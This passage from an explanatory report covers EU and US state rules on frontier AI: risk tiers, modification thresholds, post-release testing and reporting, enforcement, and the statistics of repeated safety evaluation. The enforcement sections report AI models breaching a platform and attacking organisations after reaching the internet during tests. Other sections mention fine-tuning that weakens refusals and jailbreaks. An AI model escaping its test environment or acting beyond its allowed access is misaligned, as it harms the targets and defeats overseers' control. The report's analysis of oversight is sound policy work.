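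Under the EU Code, by contrast, a small developer of a systemic-risk model stays in the tier but may give less detail in its reports. This seems better for severe risks because it reduces paperwork without assuming that a small company's model is safe.

### Use

The AI Act also has a tier for products, which it calls high-risk AI systems. A product can fall into this tier because its purpose is listed in Annex III, which includes uses in education, employment, law enforcement, border management and emergency patient triage. It can also qualify because it is, or is a safety component of, something that already needs outside approval under EU product law, such as many medical devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for the product-law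 group.

A product's risk tier depends on its intended purpose, which its supplier defines in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. The Commission's draft guidance of May 2026, summarised in the law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), treats a supplier as intending high-risk uses if it presents its product as broadly useful without excluding them. The draft also exempts some Annex III products that only prepare material for a human decision. Software that pulls up a patient's records for a nurse could qualify as preparatory, but software that recommends which patient to see first plays a "decisive role" and stays in the high-risk tier.

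A supplier can influence its own tier by how it describes its product. The Omnibus does not count functions that serve only efficiency or convenience as safety functions, so a firm might describe a triage tool as a way to shorten queues. That may not work, because the new definition of a safety component still includes a component whose failure endangers health. A firm could also write "not for triage" in the manual and sell the product to an emergency department anyway. Under the Act, the supplier's obligations can then pass to the hospital, which may know much less about the model.

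Sorting by use focuses scrutiny where a mistake would hurt someone, and a regulator can do it without knowing how the model was trained. But it misses risks that fall outside the listed uses, such as a general chatbot's help with toxins. If the triage tool and a recipe app ran on the same weights, a new jailbreak would affect both, but sorting by use would put only the triage tool under scrutiny.

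### The size of a modification

Someone who modifies a foundation model could become its provider, the EU's term for a developer, and be responsible for it as if they had made it. The European Commission's general criterion is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Because that is hard to judge, the Commission's guidelines add an indicative threshold: the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute. The Commission's *General FAQ* repeats this threshold and describes such cases as exceptional.

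If the number of weights stays the same, P cancels out of the formula for compute, and the ratio of the two amounts of compute equals the ratio of the two amounts of data. A modifier therefore crosses the threshold by training the model on about a third as much text as the developer did, which would be 5.6 trillion tokens for the triage product's base model. The software firm's 10^22 FLOP corresponds to about 4 billion tokens, which could be millions of patient records but is only 0.025% of the original training.

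The Commission sets the threshold as a fraction so that the rule treats large and small models equally, since training on the same data takes more compute for a larger model. A Commission spokesperson also told The Stack that companies making small modifications "should not be unduly burdened" with all the obligations. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* calls the thresholds relatively high, and the Commission expects few modifications to meet them for now.

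A modifier may not know how much compute the developer used and may be unable to estimate it. In that case, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other. Oddly, this means that two companies with identical models could be treated differently. If the base model took 4 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 1.33 × 10^25 FLOP for a modifier that knows this figure and 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for one that doesn't. A modification of 5 × 10^24 FLOP would make only the second a provider.

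The main weakness of the rule is that the amount of training is a poor measure of how far behaviour has changed. Researchers have weakened models' refusals with tiny amounts of fine-tuning. Removing a filter or adding a link to the pharmacy requires no training, so neither would bring a modifier closer to the threshold. The general criterion could still apply to a small change with large effects, because the number is only indicative and the guidelines aren't binding. But a company that wants a quick answer will look at the number, and very few will find that it applies to them.

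### The triage product under all five tests

Assume that the developer earns $2 billion a year and has trained no larger model.

| Test | How the case compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, EU | Four times the 10^25 threshold | The developer is in the systemic-risk tier |
| Compute, American states | 40% of the 10^26 threshold | Nobody is in the tier |
| Capability | Depends on the tests and the safety margin | The developer must place its model in a tier |
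| Revenue | Four times the $500 million threshold | No effect, because the developer has no frontier model |
| Use | Ranks emergency patients | The software firm's product is high-risk, with the main duties starting in December 2027 |
| Modification | 0.025% of the original compute, against a threshold of 33% | The firm does not become the provider of a model |

The same product therefore has two responsible companies in the EU and none under the three American laws. Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the tests classify different things and it makes sense for the developer to be responsible for the model while the software firm is responsible for the triage.

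Those two responsibilities leave a gap. If fine-tuning on patient records weakens the model's refusals, neither company's tests are likely to show it. The firm tests only how the model ranks patients. The Commission justifies the one-third rule partly on the ground that a developer can't foresee the effects of a very large modification, which implies that it should foresee the effects of smaller ones. A developer can fine-tune its model in several typical ways and test the results, but it can't test the effect of records it will never see.

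Slightly different facts would change the answers. If the base model had been trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, it would fall below the EU's compute threshold but could still rank patients just as badly. If the hospital used the same weights only to draft letters, the software firm's product would probably no longer be in the high-risk tier, but the developer's position would not change.

A base model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP would bring the developer under the American laws, but those laws still wouldn't address poor triage. They count a risk as catastrophic only if it involves a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A triage tool that quietly moved the sickest patients down the queue would do none of these.

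### Moving between tiers after release

In the EU, the developer makes the first decision about a model's tier. It estimates the compute before the main training run and notifies the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has met or will meet the threshold. If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer must keep counting compute throughout the model's life. The Commission treats everything the developer does to a model after the main run starts as part of the same model, so later training adds to the total. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP by release would enter the top tier once its developer had added slightly more than 10^24.

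The result can be different if another company does the extra training. Suppose a modifier adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP to that same model. The combined total is 1.1 × 10^25, but the modifier doesn't become a provider because the modification used less than a third of the original compute. The original developer's model is still below the threshold. Based on compute alone, neither company would have to notify the Commission, even though the modified model has enough compute for the top tier.

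The Commission can close such gaps by designating a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It can also designate distilled models and others that become dangerous with little compute, but only after someone notices them.

Moving down a tier is harder, as it should be. A developer that notifies the Commission can argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities despite the compute used to train it, but it must supply the evidence. It can't argue that its safeguards make the model safe enough, because someone still has to keep checking those safeguards. The duties continue while the Commission considers the case. If the Commission agrees, the model leaves the tier, but the developer must return to the Commission if the facts change substantially. A developer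 whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

A model's capability tier can change without any change to its weights if testers find a better way to prompt it. A competitor's release can also matter, because the EU Code exempts a model from its security commitments if a more capable one is free to download, since thieves would gain little by stealing the weaker model.

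The developer decides when a capability tier has changed, so it matters who inside the company makes the decision. The Code divides responsibility for risk into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) treats this division as the part of the Code's rules on responsibility that most needs clarification. Separating these roles would achieve little if the manager responsible for the launch date also decided whether the model had reached the next tier.

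The Omnibus gives firms a reason to avoid changing their products. A firm that lawfully sells a triage tool before the high-risk rules start can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. A hospital could therefore use an old tool for years outside the high-risk tier, while a safer new version would have to meet the full rules. The problem of material change also arises here, because the firm would need to know whether new weights from the developer count as a significant change to its own product.

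The company makes the first decision under nearly all these tests. It counts the compute, funds the capability tests, describes the product's purpose and decides whether to report a change. Outsiders can check revenue fairly easily, and a regulator can recalculate compute if it gets the training records. Checking a capability tier takes skilled testers and access to the model. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026.

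With so few people to check the results, it makes sense to let a model move up a tier more easily than down. A company should be able to move its own model into a stricter tier at once, on suspicion alone, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. Moving it into a more lenient tier should require the agreement of someone who doesn't profit from the change. The EU already requires this for compute. A model above the threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk until the Commission accepts the developer's evidence that it doesn't. Developers still largely decide capability tiers themselves, although those tiers depend most on judgement.

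## What laws and codes require after a model's release

Developers of models in a regulated tier have duties that continue after release, but these duties vary widely. The EU Code commits developers to test and monitor a model for as long as they sell it. California, New York and Illinois rely more on published reports, and Illinois will add an annual independent audit in 2028. A voluntary US federal framework that followed a June 2026 executive order covers models before release.

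### Tests and monitoring between full assessments

Signing the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is optional, and signing alone does not prove that a developer complies with the AI Act. The European Commission reports that most developers of the most advanced models have signed.

Before release, a signatory carries out a full risk assessment. The signatory identifies the systemic risks, runs evaluations, decides whether the risks are acceptable, and adds safeguards if they aren't. After release, it runs lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points. It chooses these points and justifies them in its Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it manages risk. A trigger point can be a date, an amount of training compute, a stage of development, wider access for users, more computing time per answer, or a change in the model's affordances, such as the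 tools it can use.

A developer might run a short set of cyberattack tasks every month, and again whenever it gives the model a new tool. If the scores rise sharply, the developer must investigate further and may have to repeat the full assessment. These lighter tests don't have to meet the Code's standards for rigorous evaluation, so a company can run them often and with few resources. But they can miss an ability that only skilled prompting brings out. The Code also sets no minimum number of triggers.

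The developer must also carry out post-market monitoring, which means gathering evidence about the model until it goes off sale. The Code lists eleven possible methods, including user feedback, rewards for people who report faults, and searches of forums and known malware for signs of misuse. Developers must consider the list but don't have to use every method. But a developer that sells its own chatbot must monitor the model inside it. The developer has no similar duty to monitor the model inside the hospital's letter-writer, which belongs to another company.

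Under the Code, after release the developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on sale, to its written reasoning if available, and to a version with the fewest safeguards. The developer can't train its models on the evaluators' tests without permission or retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. It normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. However, the Code doesn't define an adequate number, and the developer writes the criteria for selecting evaluators.

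### When the developer must update its report

For each model, the developer writes a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises foundation models. The report must explain why the model's risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. This is close to what Brundage and colleagues want from a certificate, except that the developer writes the report.

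A developer must update the report, and reassess the model, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its explanation. The EU Code includes five examples:

- One of the conditions listed in the report has come about.
- The model's abilities, tendencies or affordances have changed materially or are about to, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing time.
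- People are using the model in materially different ways, or companies have built it into different kinds of product.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one, which could be a competitor's.
- Evaluators have developed much better tests, or new findings suggest that the old assessment was materially wrong.

These grounds cover most of the reasons a test result goes out of date, including those that don't involve a change to the weights. If a researcher shows in October that better prompting brings out an ability the March tests missed, the fifth ground applies. But the grounds concern only systemic risk. When the hospital connects its letter-writer to the pharmacy, the new danger is limited to one customer's patients, so the developer probably has nothing to update.

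The deadline for an update depends on its cause. After an outside event, the developer has a "reasonable amount of time", which the Code doesn't specify. If the developer deliberately changes the model in a way that requires an update, it must finish the assessment and the new report before it releases the change. That work could take weeks, since the Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations. However, the developer can reuse earlier findings that are still valid.

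This rule is strict, but it applies only if the change materially undermines the earlier explanation, and the developer makes that judgement. In the hospital example, the developer trains its model a little further in October. It can release the new version at once if it decides that its earlier explanation still holds, but otherwise it may face a month of testing.

A fixed schedule partly makes up for this weakness. At least every six months, the developer must send the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models, based on a full assessment. It can skip the update in three cases:

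- The model's abilities, tendencies and affordances haven't changed since the last report.
- The developer will release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every systemic risk that the developer has identified.

The exception for unchanged models leaves a gap. If attackers learn to get around a model's filters over six months while its weights, tools and filters stay the same, the risk rises, but the schedule may not require a report because the model hasn't changed. The developer would still have to update the report if it noticed the problem, but the purpose of a schedule is to ensure that someone checks even when nobody has noticed a problem.

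Older models can also drop out of the six-monthly reporting schedule, which covers only a developer's most capable models on sale. A hospital that stays on a fixed version to avoid unexpected changes might therefore be using a model that the developer no longer reports on every six months.

The developer must send an updated report to the AI Office within five business days of approving it internally. The developer can take up to 15 more business days if it supplies an interim report and the office considers it to be acting in good faith. The Code doesn't require the office to approve these reports, so a changed model can reach customers before any official has read the full assessment. Developers publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

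### The exemption for similar models

If a developer releases a smaller and cheaper version of a model it has already assessed, repeating every test would reveal little. The EU Code therefore reduces the developer's duties if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer compares the models separately for each risk, so a new model could qualify for reduced duties on cyberattacks but not on biological weapons.

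The new model has to meet three conditions. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the harm to happen. The model must score no higher than the reference model on suitable lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. And the developer must not know of any other difference, such as a weaker safeguard, that would materially raise the risk.

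A developer that meets these conditions doesn't have to arrange independent evaluations of that risk or give outside evaluators access after release. It also doesn't have to publish a summary of a qualifying model's Model Report.

The reference model must either have been through the full assessment or have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. In the second case, a developer can rely on a model that nobody assessed under the Code, provided there are no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable.

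Small increases could add up here, as repeated patches could under Srivastava's rules. Suppose a reference model scores 48% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and three successors score 49%, 50% and 51%. A developer that compares every successor with the original will see a rise of three points, but one that uses each exempted model as the reference for the next will see only one point at a time. The Code requires a reference model released after the Code's publication to have completed the full assessment, but doesn't make clear whether an assessment shortened by the exemption is enough.

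If a reference model turns out to be less safe than it seemed, the developer has six months to find another reference or do the work it skipped. That is a long time for a severe risk, because models that resemble the reference model may share its flaws. A serious incident could require an update sooner, since the Code's fourth ground covers similar models.

### The industry objection to fixed dates

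Industry opposed regular reporting while the Code was still in draft. An unsigned submission in the German parliament's lobby register, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, objected to reports every six months on whether a company's safety measures were adequate and whether it had followed them. It argued that such reports were "not risk-based" and would divert safety engineers and researchers to writing redundant documents. It proposed updating Model Reports only after major shifts in a model's risk profile.

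The final text partly adopts this position. Developers now review whether their Frameworks are adequate, and whether they are following them, every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to doubt either. Major events can trigger a new Model Report at any time. A developer's most capable models still need an updated report every six months, but only if they have changed.

The submission also proposed that developers do little more after release than investigate reports from the companies that use their models. The final Code goes further, requiring developers to monitor their own products and give outside evaluators access to their models.

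The objection is reasonable if the model has barely changed and its users and attackers haven't changed. A six-monthly report would then repeat the last one and take time from people who could be looking for new faults. However, the submission doesn't estimate that time, so it is hard to tell how much safety work the reports would displace. Its alternative also relies entirely on triggers, which fail when a company misjudges a change.

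### Published reports and annual audits in American states

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires frontier developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". Every report must describe the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

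The Act doesn't define "substantially modified", but each large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to require a new report. Companies could use different criteria, but the public would know what they were, and an auditor could check whether each company had followed its own.

According to Levi and colleagues, the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duty to publish a framework starts a year later. Large developers therefore appear to owe Illinois reports on substantially modified models for a year before they must explain what they mean by "substantially modified".

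The annual audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the Act the first American law to require such audits. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's rules on frameworks and transparency, explains any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls.

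The company and its auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

Illinois law requires an auditor to examine a company's compliance, but not to test its models. The auditor could find that a company skipped an assessment it had promised, but might not discover that a completed assessment missed a dangerous ability. A new model doesn't trigger a new audit, so if the auditor finishes in March and the company replaces its model in April, the next audit could be almost a year away. Until then, the public would have only the company's own transparency report on the new model.

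California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act preceded the Illinois law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing a core template, with closely matching definitions and structure. Neither California nor New York requires an independent audit.

### Reporting incidents

The EU Code sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the AI Office, counted from the day the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer has two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. It must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

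Illinois and New York require developers to report an incident within 72 hours, and California requires a report within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the Illinois Act requires developers to alert the authorities within 24 hours.

The Illinois deadlines are short, but they cover few incidents. A critical safety incident must involve harm from a catastrophic risk, death or injury caused by unauthorised access to the weights or by the developer losing control of a model, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic only if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property losses.

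In the hospital example, a patient receives ten times the intended dose. If this seriously harmed the patient and the model was at fault, the EU Code would give the developer 15 days to report it, or 10 if the patient died. But this period starts only when the developer learns of the error, so the deadline is of little use if the hospital never tells the developer. The Code asks developers to inform other companies and users about any direct reporting channels, but these help only if busy doctors use them. The Illinois Act would probably not require a report, even from the largest developer.

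Two real incidents from the summer of 2026 show the same difference. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and that Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations after reaching the internet during tests. The EU Code's five-day deadline explicitly covers cyberattacks that amount to a serious breach. Under the Illinois definitions, such a breach would count only if it injured someone, caused catastrophic harm, or involved the dangerous deception described above.

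### Federal review before release

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a voluntary federal framework for how the government will vet frontier models before release. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House planned to show the details only to a select group of companies.

In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to publish the framework. Without the text, outsiders can't tell whether a major update would need a second review or whether officials check anything after release. A hospital also can't tell what a model had to do to pass the review, so it can hardly use the review as evidence.

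Congress could set public rules instead. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill sponsored by Representative Obernolte, would provide for federal oversight of the development and deployment of frontier AI. The Illinois Act already lets a developer follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the Illinois rules if the state finds that the federal requirements are equivalent, including those for independent audits and incident reports. A confidential review before release seems unlikely to qualify.

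### How the rules compare

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Who checks | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code: lighter evaluations | Points chosen by the developer | At each point | Developer | No separate report required |
| EU Code: updated Model Report after a material change | Something undermines the case that risks are acceptable | Before release for the developer's own changes; otherwise a reasonable time | Developer and, unless an exception applies, outside evaluators; AI Office receives the report | A summary where necessary |
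| EU Code: scheduled Model Report | Six months since the last report, for the most capable models | Every six months, with exceptions | As above | A summary where necessary |
| EU Code: Framework review | Doubts about the Framework, or 12 months | At least once a year | Developer | A summary of any updated Framework where necessary |
| Illinois: transparency report | New or substantially modified model | Before or at deployment | Developer; auditor checks compliance from 2028 | The report |
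| Illinois: independent audit | Calendar | Every year from 2028 | Independent auditor | A summary and a redacted report |
| Illinois: risks from internal use | Calendar | Every three months or another reasonable schedule | Developer; state agency receives a summary | Nothing required |
| Incident reports | Serious incident in the EU; critical safety incident in the states | 2 to 15 days in the EU; 72 hours in Illinois and New York; 15 days in California | AI Office or state authorities | No individual reports required in the EU or Illinois |
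| US federal framework | Planned release of a frontier model | Before release | Federal government | The framework itself is confidential |

Only the EU Code comes close to requiring continuous evaluation of the model itself. It combines monitoring, triggers and scheduled reviews, as Brundage and colleagues, among others, recommend. But the developer chooses the triggers, decides which changes are material and judges whether a model qualifies for the exemption. Outside evaluators mainly test models and don't have to check those decisions.

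In Illinois, by contrast, an independent auditor examines the company's decisions, but only once a year. The company must produce a transparency report once for each new or substantially modified version, but not for smaller changes.

Some companies will be subject to both the EU and Illinois rules, which could make each set more useful. Illinois requires a company's framework to include any criteria that trigger an update to it. If a company added its EU triggers for testing models to the same document, the Illinois auditor would have reason to check whether the company had run the tests it promised. But neither set of rules requires companies to combine them, and a company that wanted less scrutiny would keep the EU triggers in a separate document.

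### Enforcement

The European Commission gained its powers over developers of foundation models on 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the Commission can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and require a developer to reduce a risk. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A separate Commission regulation covers how it carries out evaluations, selects independent experts and runs proceedings that may lead to a fine. The Commission can therefore arrange its own tests of a model on sale instead of relying on evaluators chosen by the developer.

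Penalties in Illinois are smaller. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, $3 million is 0.03% of revenue, while the maximum EU fine would be $300 million. Paying a few Illinois penalties might cost a company less than delaying a profitable model, although it would also have to consider the damage to its reputation.

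The two breaches from the summer have led to what Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls the first enforcement test of the AI Act. The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after finding the documents they had supplied voluntarily insufficient. The requests cover security, external evaluation and "monitoring how models are used", according to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

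On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. According to Stanciuc, a Commission spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent the requests and was assessing the replies. The legal outcome is uncertain because the Act exempts research and both breaches happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the breaches could nevertheless count as a failure to assess the risks of internal research.

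A decision about escaped test agents might not settle how strictly the Commission will enforce the rules on updates. To settle that, the Commission would have to challenge a developer that called a major update immaterial or wrongly claimed the exemption for similar models. Officials would need to understand the old and new versions well enough to dispute the developer's judgement, and might need to test both.

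That kind of work takes skilled staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that found the AI Office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff to supervise foundation models by 2030. Until the office has more people, it will probably have to accept most developers' judgements about their own updates without repeating the tests.

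## The statistics of testing a model repeatedly

Triggers, scheduled tests and lapsing certificates all depend on someone noticing that a model's behaviour has changed. But scores also rise and fall by chance, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time and any test covers only a small sample of the prompts people might send. An evaluator can use statistical theory to calculate how many prompts are needed to tell a real change from a chance one. That number grows when the evaluator tests every week.

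### The precision of one test

Suppose a model refuses 97 of 100 harmful requests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool, so the score is only an estimate of how the model would do on the whole pool. The standard error (SE) measures how far such an estimate typically falls from the truth. For a pass rate p on n questions,

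SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

In this case the standard error is 1.7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, from 93.7% to 100.3%. The formula gives an impossible upper limit because it works poorly for small samples with scores near 0% or 100%. An exact calculation puts the rate of harmful answers between 0.6% and 8.5%. Halving the standard error requires four times as many prompts.

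Comparing two versions is harder because both scores are uncertain. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such comparisons, warns that a 2-point gap between two models is often within the noise even on a test with a few thousand questions. If each version answers its own set of prompts once, the number of prompts per version is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

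Here p₁ and p₂ are the old and new failure rates. The value of z₁ depends on how often the evaluator will accept a false alarm, and is 1.96 for 5%. The value of z₂ depends on the test's power, its chance of detecting a real change, and is 0.84 for 80%. To detect a rise in harmful answers from 1% to 2%, the evaluator needs 2.8² × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.01², or about 2,300 prompts per version. Detecting a rise from 1% to 1.5% would take about 7,700.

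Miller recommends giving both versions the same prompts and comparing their answers prompt by prompt, which removes the variation due to some prompts being harder. About 780 prompts are enough in the best case, where the new version fails on every prompt that the old one failed and on an equal number of others. The evaluator must still have access to the old version, or at least to its answers to those prompts.

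Test writers often produce many variants of one request, which also raises the number of prompts needed, because a model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the others. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, corrects for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per request and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten variants and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so the evaluator needs about 4,400 prompts instead of 2,300. On one reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the true standard error was three times the simple estimate.

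Running each prompt only once can also hide failures. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports failures in about 5.5% of runs even at the setting meant to make answers least random. A prompt that fails at that rate has an 84% chance of passing three runs in a row. Repeating prompts helps find such failures, but ten answers to one prompt reveal less than one answer to each of ten prompts.

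Many organisations skip these calculations. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) admit in *Test Before You Deploy* that they chose the pass thresholds for their trial by intuition.

### What a clean result proves

For rare and severe harms, an evaluator hopes to see no failures. If a model fails at rate p, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n. After n clean runs, the evaluator can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

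In Srivastava's refund example, 25 clean runs rule out only failure rates above about 12%, so the agent needed four more clean runs to show that it met the 10% limit. The number of runs needed grows quickly for rarer failures, as Kaur's calculations show. The last column uses the size of AdvBench, a popular set of 520 harmful prompts.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs required | Chance that a model failing at this rate passes all 520 prompts |
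|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 59% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 99.5% |

A clean result on AdvBench is therefore good evidence against a 1% failure rate but almost no evidence against a rate of 1 in 10,000. A service that receives a million harmful requests a year would produce about 100 harmful answers at the lower rate. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts.

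Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that did not appear in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also applies to subgroups. If a hospital finds no failures in 30,000 test letters, and only 300 of them concern children, the result rules out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 for letters in general but only above 1 in 100 for letters about children.

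Skilled attackers can make each trial more informative. Kaur gives the invented example of a red-teaming campaign that would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptably safe one 10% of the time. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. An ordinary benchmark that had to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 2,000 would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to do the same. However, the whole campaign counts as one trial, even if it includes hundreds of prompts, because each prompt builds on the last. The calculation also requires measuring how often the attackers succeed against a model known to be unsafe, and Kaur finds that developers almost never report this. For the rarest harms, improving the attacks and measuring their success rate seems more useful than writing another thousand ordinary prompts.

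### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

If a weekly test has a 5% false-alarm rate and its results are independent from week to week, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing changes is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%. An evaluator who runs such a test for each of ten risks should expect about 26 false alarms a year, and the staff who have to investigate them will probably start ignoring real alarms too.

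Checking more often makes false alarms more likely. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that an evaluator who recalculates an ordinary test after every answer, and stops at the first significant result, is certain to get one eventually even if nothing has changed. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tried a common industry version of this method, which rechecks the most recent results after each new observation. On data in which nothing had changed, it raised a false alarm in 75% of runs.

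The simplest remedy is a stricter threshold. Dividing the 5% allowance among 52 tests leaves about 0.1% for each, which keeps the chance of any false alarm during the year below 5%. In the example of a rise from 1% to 2%, the evaluator then needs about 5,100 prompts per version each week instead of 2,300. With 2,300 prompts, the power of each test falls from 80% to about 31%, and detecting the rise takes about three weeks on average.

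Dividing the allowance also requires an end date. Without one, an evaluator could assign half of the allowance to the first weekly test, a quarter to the second and so on, but by the tenth week the threshold would be 0.005%. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) show that even schedules that lower the threshold more slowly waste much of the data, because they ignore the overlap between tests.

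### Sequential tests

A **sequential test** lets the evaluator stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The classic version, published by Abraham Wald in 1945, compares two stated possibilities. Suppose the evaluator knows from long experience that the old version of a model gives harmful answers 1% of the time, and wants to know whether the new version's rate is 2%. The evaluator keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each harmful answer is twice as likely under the 2% rate, so it doubles the score. Each harmless answer is slightly less likely under that rate, so it multiplies the score by 0.98/0.99, a reduction of about 1%. The evaluator concludes that the rate has risen if the score reaches 16, and that it hasn't if the score falls to 0.21. These limits give roughly 5% false alarms and 80% power.

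On average, this test needs roughly 400 to 600 answers, while a fixed-size test would need about 800 for the same question. Both need fewer than 2,300 because the old rate is already known and the evaluator is looking only for a rise. The saving isn't guaranteed, because the total can stay between the limits for a long time if the true rate is about 1.4%. Wald's test also ends with a single decision, so an evaluator who starts a new one every week faces the original problem of repeated testing again.

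**Methods valid at any stopping time** solve that problem with a similar calculation. The total works like the stake of a gambler who starts with 1 and repeatedly bets that the rate has risen. If the rate is still 1%, the bets are fair and the expected stake stays at 1. The mathematician Jean Ville proved that such a stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. An evaluator who raises an alarm only at 20 can therefore check after every answer, for years, and the total chance of a false alarm remains at most 5%. Five harmful answers among the first 50 would be enough to raise an alarm. Statisticians call the running stake an e-process.

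The drawback is delay, which grows if the model behaves well at first. If the rate is 2% from the start, the stake takes between 800 and 900 answers on average to reach 20. If the model first behaves well for 1,000 answers, with the expected 10 harmful ones, the stake shrinks to about 0.04. When the rate then rises, the bettor must first win back those losses, which roughly doubles the wait. A year of good behaviour would delay the alarm much longer.

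Evaluators can avoid this delay by starting a new bet at regular intervals and raising an alarm when any of them succeeds, but this weakens the guarantee. Podkopaev and Ramdas cite a result that the average time between false alarms is at least 1/δ steps if each bet has a false-alarm chance of δ. With weekly steps and δ at 5%, this guarantees an average of only 20 weeks. Guaranteeing an average of 20 years requires setting δ at about 0.1% and waiting longer for each real alarm. Zhou and colleagues instead divide one stake among many possible starting dates, which preserves the original guarantee but leaves less money on each date.

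Hard comparisons can still take many queries with these methods. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a study of tests for detecting a substituted model, found that a test valid at any time needed only modestly more queries than an ideal fixed test on the easiest comparisons. On the hardest one, it reached a decision within 200 queries in only about 1% of runs.

### Monitoring a model in use

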